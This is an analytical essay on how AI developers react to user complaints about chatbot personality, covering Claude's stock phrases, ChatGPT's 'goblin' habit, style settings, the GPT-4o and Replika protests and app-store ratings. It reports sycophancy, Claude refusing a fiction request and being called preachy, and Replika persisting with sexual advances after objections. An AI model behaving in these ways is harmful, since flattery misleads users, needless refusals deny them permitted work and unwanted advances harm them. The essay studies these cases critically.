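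The calculation also generously assumes that the developer knows the size of the error. A user who writes "Stop using my name in every reply" wants to see it less often but doesn't say how much less. One user may want their name in every tenth reply, and another may never want to see it. One overshoot isn't enough to estimate k for OpenAI, or to tell whether delay or a more obedient model was its main cause.

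### Claude's stock phrases

Anthropic has had similar trouble with phrases that Claude repeats. *Claudialect* (Jadhav, 2026) traces two of them through bug reports, press coverage and new releases.

In July 2025 Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, asked a user whether it should remove some code. The user typed "Yes please", and Claude replied "You're absolutely right!", although the user had made no claim for it to agree with. The user filed a bug report. The technology site The Register wrote about the habit on 13 August, and by early September someone was running a website that counted how often Claude used the phrase each day. On 29 September Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 and said it had trained the model to be less sycophantic.

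Jadhav claims only that people were complaining about other words by the new year, not that the release ended the phrase. No one has shown that the complaints caused the training, either. The change fits the complaint, so this is a matched link, but a weak one. Anthropic had been testing for sycophancy since 2022, three years before the bug report, and had its own reasons to reduce it. The Register's story also appeared less than seven weeks before the release, when much of the work on the model was probably finished. The publicity may have affected what Anthropic announced more than how it trained the model.

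By mid-2026 some users had the opposite complaint. *Is AI Picking a Fight with Me?* (2026) reports that Bram Cohen, the creator of BitTorrent, guessed that Claude had become grumpy because of a clumsy attempt to make it less sycophantic. If he is right, this was another overcorrection, but the link is only suggested. Grush (2026), in *I used to love Claude*, instead suspects that Anthropic tightened its safeguards after the US government called one of its models, Fable 5, a security risk.

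Grush's experience shows how hard these complaints are to interpret. Claude refused to help him with a short story in which aliens cast doubt on religious history, even after he explained that it was fiction. When he repeated the same prompts in a new conversation with the same model, it helped without objecting. Models choose their words partly at random, so someone who tries a request only once may mistake an unlucky answer for a change of personality. In a poll under his article, 36% of 168 voters found Claude far too preachy, and 39% had had no problems. People who read an article about Claude getting worse are unlikely to be representative of its users, so the true share of dissatisfied users is probably lower.

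The phrase "load-bearing" has been much more persistent. Builders use it for a wall that holds up a house, but Claude began applying it to functions, paragraphs and arguments. One user counted 0.5 uses per 10,000 words in Claude Opus 4.6 and 12 in Opus 4.7. Jadhav considers one person's count weak evidence for the exact figures, but thinks the complaints are consistent enough to put the increase beyond doubt.

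A user filed a bug report about the word on 26 April 2026. A discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News about how to stop it drew 229 comments, and at least five websites published instructions. People also added rules against the word to a file of standing instructions that Claude Code reads, but they still reported it in the later models Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. There was no visible correction, so there is no link between complaints and a correction to grade. Anthropic may have tried to remove the word and failed, or may have had more important things to fix. A history of public influence can easily omit cases like this one and make developers seem more responsive than they are.

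The way training works may also help such a habit persist. At 12 uses per 10,000 words, "load-bearing" won't appear in most 200-word answers, and where it does, it may fit well. A grader who scores one answer at a time therefore has little reason to object, even though someone who reads 10,000 words of Claude's writing in a day will see it about a dozen times.

People also come across Claude's phrases in text that others have generated. A complaint on slhck.info (2026) lists several that the writer has seen on LinkedIn, in spam and in messages from colleagues, including "Honest caveat" and "It's not X, it's Y". These readers can't change the model's style, because they aren't the ones using it.

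### Settings for people who want opposite things

Claude Code also contains strange words that hardly anyone complains about. While it works, it displays a verb such as "Flibbertigibbeting" or "Moonwalking", picked at random from a list of about 185 that people at Anthropic wrote. Fans have compiled a dictionary of them and can vote for their favourites. Jadhav argues that people complain less about these verbs because they can replace the list with their own, whereas they can't switch off a habit the model learned in training. This may be part of the reason, but a silly verb also does less harm on a waiting screen than in the middle of an explanation.

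Settings are most useful when users disagree. Suppose half of an assistant's users want it at +1 on a scale of warmth and the other half want it at −1. A default of 0 leaves everyone one point away from what they want. A default of +1 satisfies the first half and leaves the second half two points away. If the developer responds to the second half's complaints by moving the default to −1, the first half will complain. The default can swing back and forth like this even if the developer measures preferences accurately and responds without delay. A setting lets all users choose the level of warmth they want.

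In November 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 with a wider choice of styles. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI walks a tricky tightrope with GPT-5.1’s eight new personalities*, notes that some users had found earlier models too cheerful and sycophantic, while others had objected to the changes OpenAI made afterwards, including those who wanted GPT-5 to be warmer. PhoneArena's *OpenAI has learned from its mistakes* lists the options as Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient, Nerdy and Cynical.

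In December 2025 OpenAI added four controls, for warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists. Users can set each one to More, Default or Less. By October 2026 the "Nerdy" style was gone, leaving seven styles including the default (Komando, 2026, *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader*). Seven styles and four controls with three positions each give 7 × 3⁴ = 567 combinations. OpenAI can't test all of these as thoroughly as it tests the default, and a fault in a rarely chosen combination may annoy too few people to attract attention.

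Little is known about how many people use the settings. Komando writes that most people have never opened them and that almost nobody she knows has touched them, but this is anecdotal. The best figure comes from OpenAI, which found in its investigation of goblins that "Nerdy" produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses. If all seven alternatives to the default had been that popular, the default would still have produced 82.5%. The other styles may have been more or less popular than "Nerdy", and a share of responses isn't a share of users. Still, low use would be unsurprising, since people rarely change software settings.

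The GPT-5.2 complaints also suggest that settings can't replace a good default. The warmth control had been available since December, yet people were still cancelling subscriptions over ChatGPT's tone, and OpenAI decided to change the model. Many of those users may not have known about the control. It may also have done little for them, because a model that has learned to calm people it takes to be in distress could keep doing so in a cooler tone.

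Settings have other limits. Komando warns that the chosen style affects how ChatGPT talks to the user but not the emails or posts it writes for them. Saved instructions such as "be encouraging" can also weaken or override a blunter style. She also says the controls change tone but not accuracy. That is a sensible warning not to trust a blunt answer more, but it may not be entirely true, because Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that even a system prompt asking for warmth made models somewhat less accurate.

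### How the "Nerdy" style spread

A personality offered as a setting can affect people who didn't choose it, as ChatGPT's goblins showed, even though the setting appears to keep that personality separate from the rest of the product.

For users who chose "Nerdy", OpenAI used a system prompt to instruct the model to be a playful, wise mentor and "undercut pretension through playful use of language". OpenAI had paired this prompt with the training reward that turned out to favour words for creatures.

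"Nerdy" responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response, on average, as responses in other styles. But a third of the mentions still appeared in conversations with people who hadn't asked for them.

OpenAI tracked how the habit spread by testing the model during training with and without the "Nerdy" prompt. Mentions of creatures increased by nearly the same proportion in both cases, although the reward applied only when the prompt was present. The same network produces every style, so training that makes a word more likely in one style can make it more likely in others. Reusing the model's answers as training examples then reinforced the habit without any reward or prompt. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Further investigation also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons,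 though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

Complaints about GPT-5.1 were a stated reason for OpenAI's first check for verbal habits. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that by the time of GPT-5.4, some users were complaining that "goblin" appeared in "almost every conversation". OpenAI's staff had noticed the increase too, so the second investigation can't be attributed to the complaints alone.

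When OpenAI retired the "Nerdy" style in March 2026, GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often, but the habit carried over to the next model. GPT-5.5 never had the style, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without it, because GPT-5.5's training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. This delay, which let the habit persist here, also makes corrections overshoot.

OpenAI therefore told GPT-5.5 in Codex not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". The instruction appeared twice in the prompt, which OpenAI had published as part of Codex's code. It drew public attention, and OpenAI published an explanation within days. The explanation included a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for people who had liked the goblins.

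## What happens when users fight for a personality they have lost

People who missed ChatGPT's goblins could get them back with one command. Usually, users who want a personality back have to persuade the company to restore it. Users of the companion app Replika did this in 2023, as did fans of GPT-4o in August 2025. The fans protested even more when OpenAI retired GPT-4o for good in February 2026, but they failed to get it back.

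### Replika's change of subject

Replika offers an AI companion that can act as a friend, partner or spouse. In early 2023 its paid features included erotic role-play, in which the companion reciprocated flirting and sexual messages. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that roughly half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their companion.

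On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company had 20 days to comply or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. It tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for all users worldwide without telling them first. When users flirted, their companions now replied "let's change the subject" instead of flirting back.

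The order explains the timing, but not why adults outside Italy lost the feature too. The company may have expected other regulators to follow, or not wanted to run two versions. Users didn't know the reason or how long the change would last. Some wrote that they were "in crisis", and moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. The word "refund" appeared in 3 posts in Replika's Reddit communities in the month before the change, and in 321 during the rest of February.

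On 24 March, seven weeks after the order, Replika's parent company, Luka, let people who had signed up before 1 February return to their original companions, role-play included. De Freitas and colleagues describe this as a response to the protest. The cut-off date supports their explanation, because it limited role-play to the people who had lost it. If Luka had simply decided that role-play was harmless, it would have had little reason to exclude newer customers. The Italian authority fined Luka €5 million in 2025, and Italy still bans the app, as Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues*, an article in the Harvard Gazette.

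### Just over 24 hours without GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and made it the default in ChatGPT. Most users lost access to GPT-4o that day, after it had been the default for 451 days. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration.

Many users found GPT-5 cold and its answers short. One wrote on Reddit that it was "wearing the skin" of their "dead friend". Sam Altman joined the discussion and called the image "evocative". Others had lost a tool they worked with. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes someone who had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden loss a huge blow.

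Altman announced that GPT-4o would return, but only for paying subscribers, just over 24 hours after OpenAI said it was withdrawing its older models. Business Today's *OpenAI adjusts GPT-5 personality after user pushback, restores GPT-4o for paid users* (2025) quotes several of his comments from those days. He wrote that OpenAI had "for sure underestimated" how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities, even though GPT-5 did better in most ways. He thought people's attachment to particular models "feels different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology. He admitted that "suddenly deprecating" models users depended on for work was a mistake.

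On 10 August he also warned that although most users can tell reality from fiction or role-play, a small percentage cannot, and that OpenAI did not want its models to reinforce delusions in mentally fragile people. Within three days, he had restored the model and raised a concern about some of the people who wanted it.

The protest almost certainly caused the reversal. OpenAI later confirmed that it had brought GPT-4o back after "clear feedback" from some of its paying users. The company could act within a day because it only had to offer an existing model again.

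### Warmer, but not the same

On Friday 15 August OpenAI announced a different remedy, which was to make GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" because of feedback that the model had felt too formal. In the announcement, quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*, OpenAI promised small touches such as "Good question" and "Great start", and said that internal tests had shown no rise in sycophancy. It didn't mention a test of accuracy. That omission is worrying because experiments by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that warmth training can make models less accurate.

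Restoring GPT-4o affected only those who chose to use it, but making GPT-5 warmer changed the default for everyone, including people who had liked it as it was. One of them asked OpenAI not to make "the silent majority" suffer because of "the vocal minority". Another complained that the change served people who become attached to AI instead of using it as a tool.

Making GPT-5 more sycophantic didn't satisfy GPT-4o's most devoted fans. One user, quoted by Tangermann in *OpenAI Announces That It's Making GPT-5 More Sycophantic After User Backlash*, said that GPT-4o could read the room and that GPT-5 now offered only "kindness as a label". Another, who had named their companion Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

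De Freitas and colleagues have an explanation that fits these replies. They argue that people track whether a companion is still the same individual, much as they do with a relative who has dementia, and grieve when they think the original has gone. A friendlier successor doesn't help with that, because someone who thinks of Rui as a person sees the successor as a stranger.

It is an open question whether GPT-5 was colder in the ways people described. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested and rejected the claim that the newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. People can correctly notice that a model's manner has changed but misidentify what is different. They also notice changes that nobody has announced. In *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, about 22% of the discussions of models concerned a personality that seemed to drift while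 the version stayed the same.

### The second retirement, and GPT-5.6

After GPT-4o came back, using it was not quite the same as before. In September 2025, OpenAI's Nick Turley confirmed that the system could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. People who valued GPT-4o mainly for such conversations therefore lost much of the benefit of having it back.

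On 29 January 2026, OpenAI gave 15 days' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI (2026) said that the earlier feedback had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had more personality and more settings for warmth and style. It also said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. An unsigned article, *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o Model From ChatGPT Consumer App*, puts this at roughly 800,000 people.

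The 0.1% figure understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could use it. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) points out that only paying subscribers had the menu for choosing a model. Most ChatGPT users don't pay. If one user in twenty had the menu, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with a choice, which is still a small minority.

OpenAI retired the model on 13 February as planned. It had said that nothing would change "at this time" for developers who used GPT-4o through its programming interface. Four days after the retirement, according to Wu, it removed the version that matched ChatGPT's from that interface, and the newest fixed version left dated from November 2024. Developers could still use a GPT-4o, but not the one that most of the protesters had been talking to.

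Later models were available for much less time. OpenAI retired GPT-5.5 on 14 October 2026, less than six months after its release, as Дорошенко reports in *OpenAI відправляє GPT-5.5 «на пенсію» через пів року після релізу*. It released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*) and announced in November that it would retire the model on 23 December. Users protested on X at losing a favourite model, according to Qué!'s *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (2026), and Blake quotes one reaction as "this is painful". GPT-5.6 will have been available for 167 days, compared with 641 for GPT-4o, so people evidently don't need years to become attached to a model.

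### Why protest won in August and lost in February

| Change | Warning | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Replika removes erotic role-play, February 2023 | None | Luka restored it for existing users after seven weeks |
| OpenAI replaces GPT-4o, August 2025 | OpenAI had advertised GPT-5, but the removal was a surprise | OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users after about a day |
| OpenAI retires GPT-4o, February 2026 | 15 days | GPT-4o stayed retired |
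| OpenAI retires GPT-5.6, December 2026 | About four weeks | Retirement still due on 23 December |

The volume of protest doesn't explain these outcomes. Wu collected 61,846 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o between August 2025 and March 2026. Posting peaked in August, then reached its highest level around the retirement in February, when the campaign failed.

The number of people affected explains more. On 7 August, GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, so OpenAI could not know how many users would leave, and the protest gave it new information about demand. By February, OpenAI had six months of data on who chose GPT-4o when they had the option, and it could compare the posts with those figures.

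Money mattered too, but it can't be the whole answer. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* attributes the August reversal to requests from paying customers, and Replika's users were asking for refunds. But the people who lost GPT-4o in February were also paying customers. If all 800,000 of them paid $20 a month and one in ten cancelled, OpenAI would have lost $1.6 million a month, a small sum for a company of its size.

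Retiring the old model would, however, have saved OpenAI the cost of running it. A company has to keep every model it offers loaded on expensive machines, which it uses least efficiently when few people send requests. Staff also have to maintain and test each model. OpenAI alluded to this when it wrote that retiring models lets it concentrate on the ones most people use. It hasn't published the cost, so nobody outside the company can say how much it influenced the decision.

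OpenAI also had reasons to welcome GPT-4o's retirement. By February ChatGPT was the subject of lawsuits over harm to people's mental health, and OpenAI had listed less "emotional reliance" among GPT-5's advantages over GPT-4o. In November 2025 a member of its technical staff had called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon, in a post he later deleted. The retirement announcement mentions none of this, so a link between the lawsuits and the retirement is only suggested, though OpenAI's lawyers probably had an opinion on retiring the model.

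The remaining explanation is advance notice, which probably accounts for much of the difference. Both successful protests followed a removal that users hadn't expected. In August, Altman admitted that *suddenly* withdrawing models was a mistake, which OpenAI could correct without keeping any model forever. It has since announced retirement dates in advance. The August protest thus seems to have had a lasting effect on how OpenAI retires models, but much less effect on whether it retires them. Four cases can't settle whether notice made the difference, because the ones with notice also had better replacements and fewer users.

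Lai's analysis suggests why surprise provokes so much anger. She studied 1,482 English posts under the hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025. Of the 31 posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", 51.6% also demanded rights, choice or consent, compared with 14.9% of posts with little or no such language. Coercive language had no similar link to expressions of grief. The sample of 31 is tiny, but the pattern suggests that some people were protesting against how OpenAI had made the decision, not only against losing GPT-4o.

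### What researchers measured

De Freitas and colleagues surveyed 101 Replika users, who rated their relationship with Replika as closer and more satisfying than the one with a close friend, though less so than the one with a close relative. Another 120 users imagined permanently losing various things and rated how much they would mourn each on a 100-point scale. Replika scored 64, a pet 75 and a favourite brand 47. The researchers recruited both groups from Replika's online communities, so the figures describe its keenest users.

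They then compared 12,793 Reddit posts from before and after Replika removed erotic role-play. Posts rose from 93 to 374 a day, and the total number that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 (0.13% of posts) to 63 (0.65%). Sentiment worsened much more than it had over the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update, so the season and a general dislike of updates are unlikely explanations.

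Reddit posts can't show what would have happened without the change, so the researchers also ran an experiment with 320 users of companion apps. Participants imagined an update after which their companion either stayed the same or turned cold and rejected them. Some also read that they could return to the original. Among those who imagined a cold companion, this option reduced mourning by about a quarter, from 50.6 to 39.0 on the 100-point scale. Among those who imagined an unchanged companion, it slightly raised mourning, perhaps because it made them wonder what they had lost.

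A later study led by De Freitas, reported in the Harvard Gazette, added the launch of GPT-5 and covered 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each update. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika communities and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT communities. Among posts expressing attachment-related loss, about 20% for Replika and 15% for ChatGPT also mentioned mental health. De Freitas cautions that these mentions are not diagnoses and that people who post on Reddit are likely to be heavy users. He expects average users to react similarly but less strongly.

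*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 changes on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. It used a model to predict what people would have written without each change, based on their community's earlier posts and trends in other communities. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts all rose immediately after the changes. Reactions tended to be worse when the change cut off more of the relationship and when the company offered less help with the transition, such as data export or temporary access to the old version.

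The way the researchers chose those changes probably exaggerates the average harm. Unless an app closed or users lost their companion entirely, they included a change only if there was a documented negative reaction to it, so the sample leaves out quiet updates that upset nobody. The comparison between more and less harmful changes is more reliable than the average, and more useful to a company that has already decided to retire something.

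### A few hundred accounts

All these studies rely heavily on people who post or who belong to fan communities, a few of whom post a great deal. Lai's 1,482 posts came from 381 accounts. More than half of the accounts posted once, while the ten most active wrote 28.1% of the posts, and one wrote 79. Wu's much larger collection came from 6,270 accounts, which posted about ten times each on average over eight months. If GPT-4o had 800,000 daily users, the number of accounts was less than 1% of that figure.

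Only some of the protesters were mourning a companion. About 27% of the posts Lai studied expressed attachment, 13% described dependence on GPT-4o for work or similar tasks, and 6% did both. Most fitted none of her categories. Among the posts in Wu's collection that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust and an ongoing relationship, the most common reasons, but users' rights and the lack of an equivalent replacement each appeared in more than a quarter. More posts demanded that OpenAI explain and answer for its decisions than demanded the model back. These percentages are provisional because GPT-4o mini, a smaller model related to GPT-4o, sorted the posts, and Wu had not finished checking its classifications against human judgement.

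How loudly users protest is a poor guide to how much they have lost in total. Suppose a company retires a model. A thousand users are deeply attached to it and lose 50 points of well-being each, while 50,000 mildly preferred it to its replacement and lose 2 points each. The mild group loses 100,000 points in total, twice as much as the attached group. But hardly anyone campaigns over a loss of 2 points, so the company hears almost entirely from the attached users.

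The company may still have good reason to listen to the users who campaign. Someone who loses 50 points may be in a mental health crisis, which is worse than 25 people being mildly annoyed. But the company shouldn't treat the campaign as a survey of what its users want. OpenAI came close to that mistake when it made GPT-5 warmer for everyone, and avoided it when it restored GPT-4o as an option.

### Harm from change, or reward for dependence

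On one reading, these protests reveal real harm. People built habits, projects and relationships around a product, and a company took it away overnight. Distress rose just after the changes, and it rose more where the changes were more severe. Do and colleagues also cite an experiment by Kim and others in which a warning before the end of an immersive AI conversation reduced feelings of loss, especially in people who were strongly attached. This suggests that the distress depends partly on how the ending is handled, not only on the attachment.

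Giving in to users who want a lost personality back also rewards dependence. Researchers led by Aalto University followed the posts of nearly 2,000 Replika users and found that the app supported them, but that their language also showed increasing signs of distress. "Over time, people stop reaching out," said Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes lower well-being among people with few social ties who sought emotional support from AI companions. Distress may lead people to the apps, so neither finding proves that companions caused it.

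*Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher who warned that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. If companies bring back the models that people mourn and retire those that people merely find useful, the personalities that survive will be the ones that create the most attachment. GPT-4o, the only ChatGPT model that a protest brought back, was unusually agreeable even after OpenAI reversed the April 2025 update that had made it more flattering.

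The dependence reading and the harm reading can both be true of the same person, and both predict grief, so evidence of grief doesn't favor either one. Following people for months would help more. Quick recovery and more time with friends would support the dependence reading, while staying worse off would support the harm reading. The Reddit studies follow communities rather than individuals, so they may miss people who recover and stop posting.

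Distress also doesn't show that a change was wrong. Character.AI, another companion app, barred users under 18 from open-ended chat in late 2025, after a 14-year-old user's suicide and the legal pressure that followed. Some users found this very distressing, but few people would conclude that the company should have left the chats open.

Restoring a model can prolong users' distress. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) examined posts about lost AI companions in five Reddit communities. People who thought a change was reversible often kept trying to undo it, while those who had ended the relationship themselves showed a greater sense of closure. OpenAI's reversal in August gave GPT-4o's fans good reason to think the next retirement would be reversible too, which may be partly why they fought it so hard.

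The two readings disagree much more about whether a company should retire a model than about how. A known end date, a way to export conversations and a period with both models would reduce the shock without promising anyone that the old personality will last. OpenAI offers part of this to companies and universities, which can switch on some older models for a limited transition period, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. Ordinary subscribers in effect had six more months with GPT-4o after its return, but for most of that time they didn't know when their access would end.

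## What app-store ratings and downloads say about personality

The campaign to keep GPT-4o came from a few thousand accounts, but far more people rate apps. On 5 November 2026 ChatGPT had 67.3 million ratings on Google Play and a score of 4.8 out of 5, according to an aggregator's page, *ChatGPT Reviews, Pricing & Alternatives*. The score is a weak test of whether people like a chatbot's manner, because it also reflects price, crashes and sign-in problems. With this many ratings, it also barely changes when thousands of people complain.

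### How the stores calculate a rating

Apple shows one summary rating per territory, on the app's product page and in search results. Apple's *Ratings, reviews, and responses* says developers can reset this rating when they release a new version, but advises doing so sparingly because having few ratings may discourage downloads. A reset applies worldwide, and developers can't reverse it (Apple's *Reset an app summary rating*). A developer could therefore clear the rating after an unpopular personality update, but the written reviews would remain.

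Google Play never resets an app's ratings. Google's *View and analyze your app's ratings and reviews* explains that the public score gives more weight to recent ratings, and that each user can rate an app once and change the rating later. Google generally holds new ratings back for about 24 hours to check for suspicious activity, though the developer can read new reviews immediately. Since November 2021, phone users have seen a score based on ratings from their own country. *Making Ratings and Reviews better for users and developers* (Grinsted, Lin and Koh, 2021) announced that change and confirmed that Google also considers ratings when deciding which apps to feature.

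Users of both stores rate the app, but a chatbot's personality mostly depends on a model that runs on the developer's servers. OpenAI can replace that model without releasing a new version of the app. Google lets developers break down their ratings by app version, country, language and device, but not by model, so OpenAI's staff would have to compare the dates of reviews with the dates of model changes to look for a connection. Google also measures how certain common topics, such as design, speed, stability and sign-up, affect an app's rating, but tone is not one of them. Staff can still search the reviews for words like "preachy".

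Developers also influence when people leave a rating. Apple advises them to ask when users are most likely to be satisfied, such as after completing a task, and shows each user at most three requests a year. Apple's *Requesting App Store reviews* notes that people can switch these requests off. Google also limits requests and tells developers not to ask "Do you like the app?" first, which would let them send only happy users to the rating screen. Even within these rules, a chatbot could ask for a rating just after praising someone's essay, and the flattery could raise its ratings.

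### How 5,000 angry reviews can disappear

Developers care about ratings because ratings affect sales. *The Effect of Word of Mouth on Sales* (Judith Chevalier and Dina Mayzlin, 2006) compared the same books on Amazon and Barnes & Noble. When a book's reviews improved on one site, its sales there rose relative to the other site, and one-star reviews had a bigger effect than five-star reviews. *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue* (Michael Luca, 2011) examined Yelp ratings of Seattle restaurants. Yelp rounds scores to the nearest half star, so Luca could compare restaurants just above and just below a rounding point, which are nearly identical in quality but display different scores. An extra star raised revenue by 5 to 9%, but only for independent restaurants, not for chains, which diners already know.

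ChatGPT is more like a chain in this respect. Few people who download it need a star rating to tell them what it is.

Its average is also very hard to move. Suppose an app has a million ratings that average 4.8, and then 5,000 people give it one star because they dislike its new tone:

(1,000,000 × 4.8 + 5,000 × 1) ÷ 1,005,000 ≈ 4.78

If an app with a million ratings averaging 4.8 receives 5,000 one-star reviews, a store that shows one decimal place will still display 4.8. It would take more than 13,000 one-star ratings to lower the average below 4.75 and change the display to 4.7. But if the app normally gets 500 one-star reviews a week and the extra 5,000 all arrive in one week, that week's count rises to 5,500. Anyone watching the count would notice immediately and would learn why it had risen by reading the reviews.

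Google's weighting makes a sudden change more visible, though its help page gives no formula. If only the latest 100,000 ratings counted, and 5,000 of them were one-star ratings about tone while the rest averaged 4.8, the score would be 4.61. For a small app with 2,000 ratings that average 4.8, just 100 new one-star ratings would lower the score to 4.62, even without weighting. An unpopular change of personality is therefore a much greater risk for a new companion app than for ChatGPT, because its score moves more easily and its customers are more likely to rely on it.

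The people who leave ratings are also unusual. In *Can Online Reviews Reveal a Product's True Quality?* (2006), Nan Hu, Paul Pavlou and Jennifer Zhang found that ratings for about half of the Amazon products they studied had two peaks, one high and one low. They suggested that people mostly write reviews to brag or to moan, while those with moderate opinions stay silent. Chatbot reviews follow the same pattern. Half of the 17,012 English-language reviews analysed in *What Users Think of Generative AI* (Hossain, Jahan and Shammo, 2026) gave five stars, and another quarter gave one. The reviews covered ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude, DeepSeek and Perplexity.

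Many complaints about tone are mild, so app-store reviews probably miss them. A user who is slightly tired of hearing "Great question!" probably won't write a review about it.

### What reviewers complain about

Hossain and colleagues used software to group the reviews by topic and to classify each one as positive, neutral or negative. About 38% were negative. Their figures also make it possible to estimate how much of that negativity came from each of the main practical problems:

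| Topic | Share of all reviews | Negative reviews within the topic | Estimated share of all negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in and accounts | 3.3% | 89% | 8% |
| Subscriptions and price | 2.3% | 73% | 4% |
| Message limits | 2.4% | 62% | 4% |
| Server errors | 1.0% | 83% | 2% |
| Advertising | 0.4% | 91% | 1% |

Together, these five topics make up about a fifth of the negative reviews. None of the study's main topics was personality. The closest was a group of 84 reviews, 0.5% of the total, that the researchers labelled "Copilot companion feel". Its typical words included "love" and "friend".

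The software may have missed complaints about personality. It grouped reviews well when people used the same words, as they do for a phone number or a subscription, but it did badly with abstract subjects. Its groupings almost never matched human readers' judgments about which reviews concerned trust, privacy or usability. People who dislike a chatbot's manner might call it cold, preachy, fake or patronising, so their reviews could easily have ended up in broad topics such as general quality, or among the 27% that the software left ungrouped.

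The human check couldn't have found complaints about personality either. Two people sorted 300 of the reviews into 12 categories, including price, limits and the quality of answers, but none of the categories covered tone. They would have had to file a review like "It talks to me like I'm five" under something else. The study therefore gives a rough minimum for practical complaints but no usable figure for complaints about personality.

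The researchers also dropped reviews of fewer than ten words, about two-thirds of the English reviews they had collected. The short reviews averaged 4.41 stars and the longer ones 3.54. The longer reviews therefore came from a less satisfied minority, and the shares in the table would be lower among all reviewers.

*Understanding the Challenges and Opportunities of Generative AI Apps* (AlMulla, Assi and Hassan, 2025), a much larger study, did find personality among the main subjects of reviews. It used a language model to sort about a million Google Play reviews of 171 apps by topic, and "Emotional Connection" was among the ten most prominent. Early reviews on this topic treated emotional conversations as a novelty, while later ones raised dependency and addiction. The study also tracked complaints about content rules and censorship, some of which concern how readily a model refuses requests.

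The two studies differ in method and in the apps they cover. A language model can group "cold" and "like talking to a wall" as similar complaints. But the larger study covered many more kinds of app than the six assistants, and people who download an app for company are more likely to review its character.

### Sexual advances from Replika

The most detailed study of complaints about a chatbot's behaviour concerns Replika, the companion app that removed erotic role-play in February 2023. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, collected 154,315 Google Play reviews from September 2017 to October 2023. After removing very short and very long reviews, they kept 35,105 with negative sentiment. They had GPT-3.5 search these for complaints about unwanted sexual behaviour and checked the 1,040 it flagged. The final set contained 800 reviews, or 2.3% of the negative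 ones. The true number is probably higher, because they did not check every review GPT-3.5 passed over.

In 177 of the 800 reviews, users said Replika kept making advances after they had objected. In another 106, users said it had sent unwanted photos or asked them for photos. In 93, users complained that the app started a sexual conversation and then asked them to pay to continue it. Some users had chosen a "friend" or "brother" setting and still received advances, and 21 reviewers said they were minors.

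Some users also reported that voting down the model's replies, the official way to correct it, made no difference. By August 2021 Replika was using its own version of GPT-2, further trained on user feedback. One reviewer suspected that other people had taught the chatbot to behave like this. That is plausible, since users who enjoyed flirting would have approved of replies that others found disturbing, but the study can't test it.

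The harassment complaints became more common around September 2022, when Replika's avatars began sending selfies, some of them erotic. They peaked at 2.97% of a month's reviews. The paper gives the date of the peak as December 2023, but its data end two months before that, and its timeline suggests December 2022. Even in the peak month, a developer that ranked complaints by frequency would have put harassment far down the list.

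After Replika restricted sexual content in early 2023, these complaints fell sharply. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024) attributes the restriction to users' outrage at the chatbot's advances. Namvarpour and colleagues instead describe hostile press coverage followed by the Italian regulator's order, and the dates support their account. Users had been making these complaints since 2017, but Replika extended erotic selfies to male avatars in December 2022, when complaints were at their highest, and changed course only after the order. The reviews may still have contributed indirectly, because journalists and officials could read them.

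The reviews are good evidence that the restriction worked for one group of users. But they can't show whether it was popular, because the study counted only complaints about harassment, and the people who lost a romantic partner had the opposite complaint.

### A record month during complaints about tone

Downloads are even less informative about tone than ratings are. In January 2026, when users were complaining that GPT-5.2 tried to calm them down for no reason, ChatGPT had its best month yet, with an estimated 56 million downloads. In *Another Billion Dollar Month*, a report from the app-analytics firm Appfigures, Ariel (2026) describes reviews of the new model as mixed but notes that new releases usually bring in new users.

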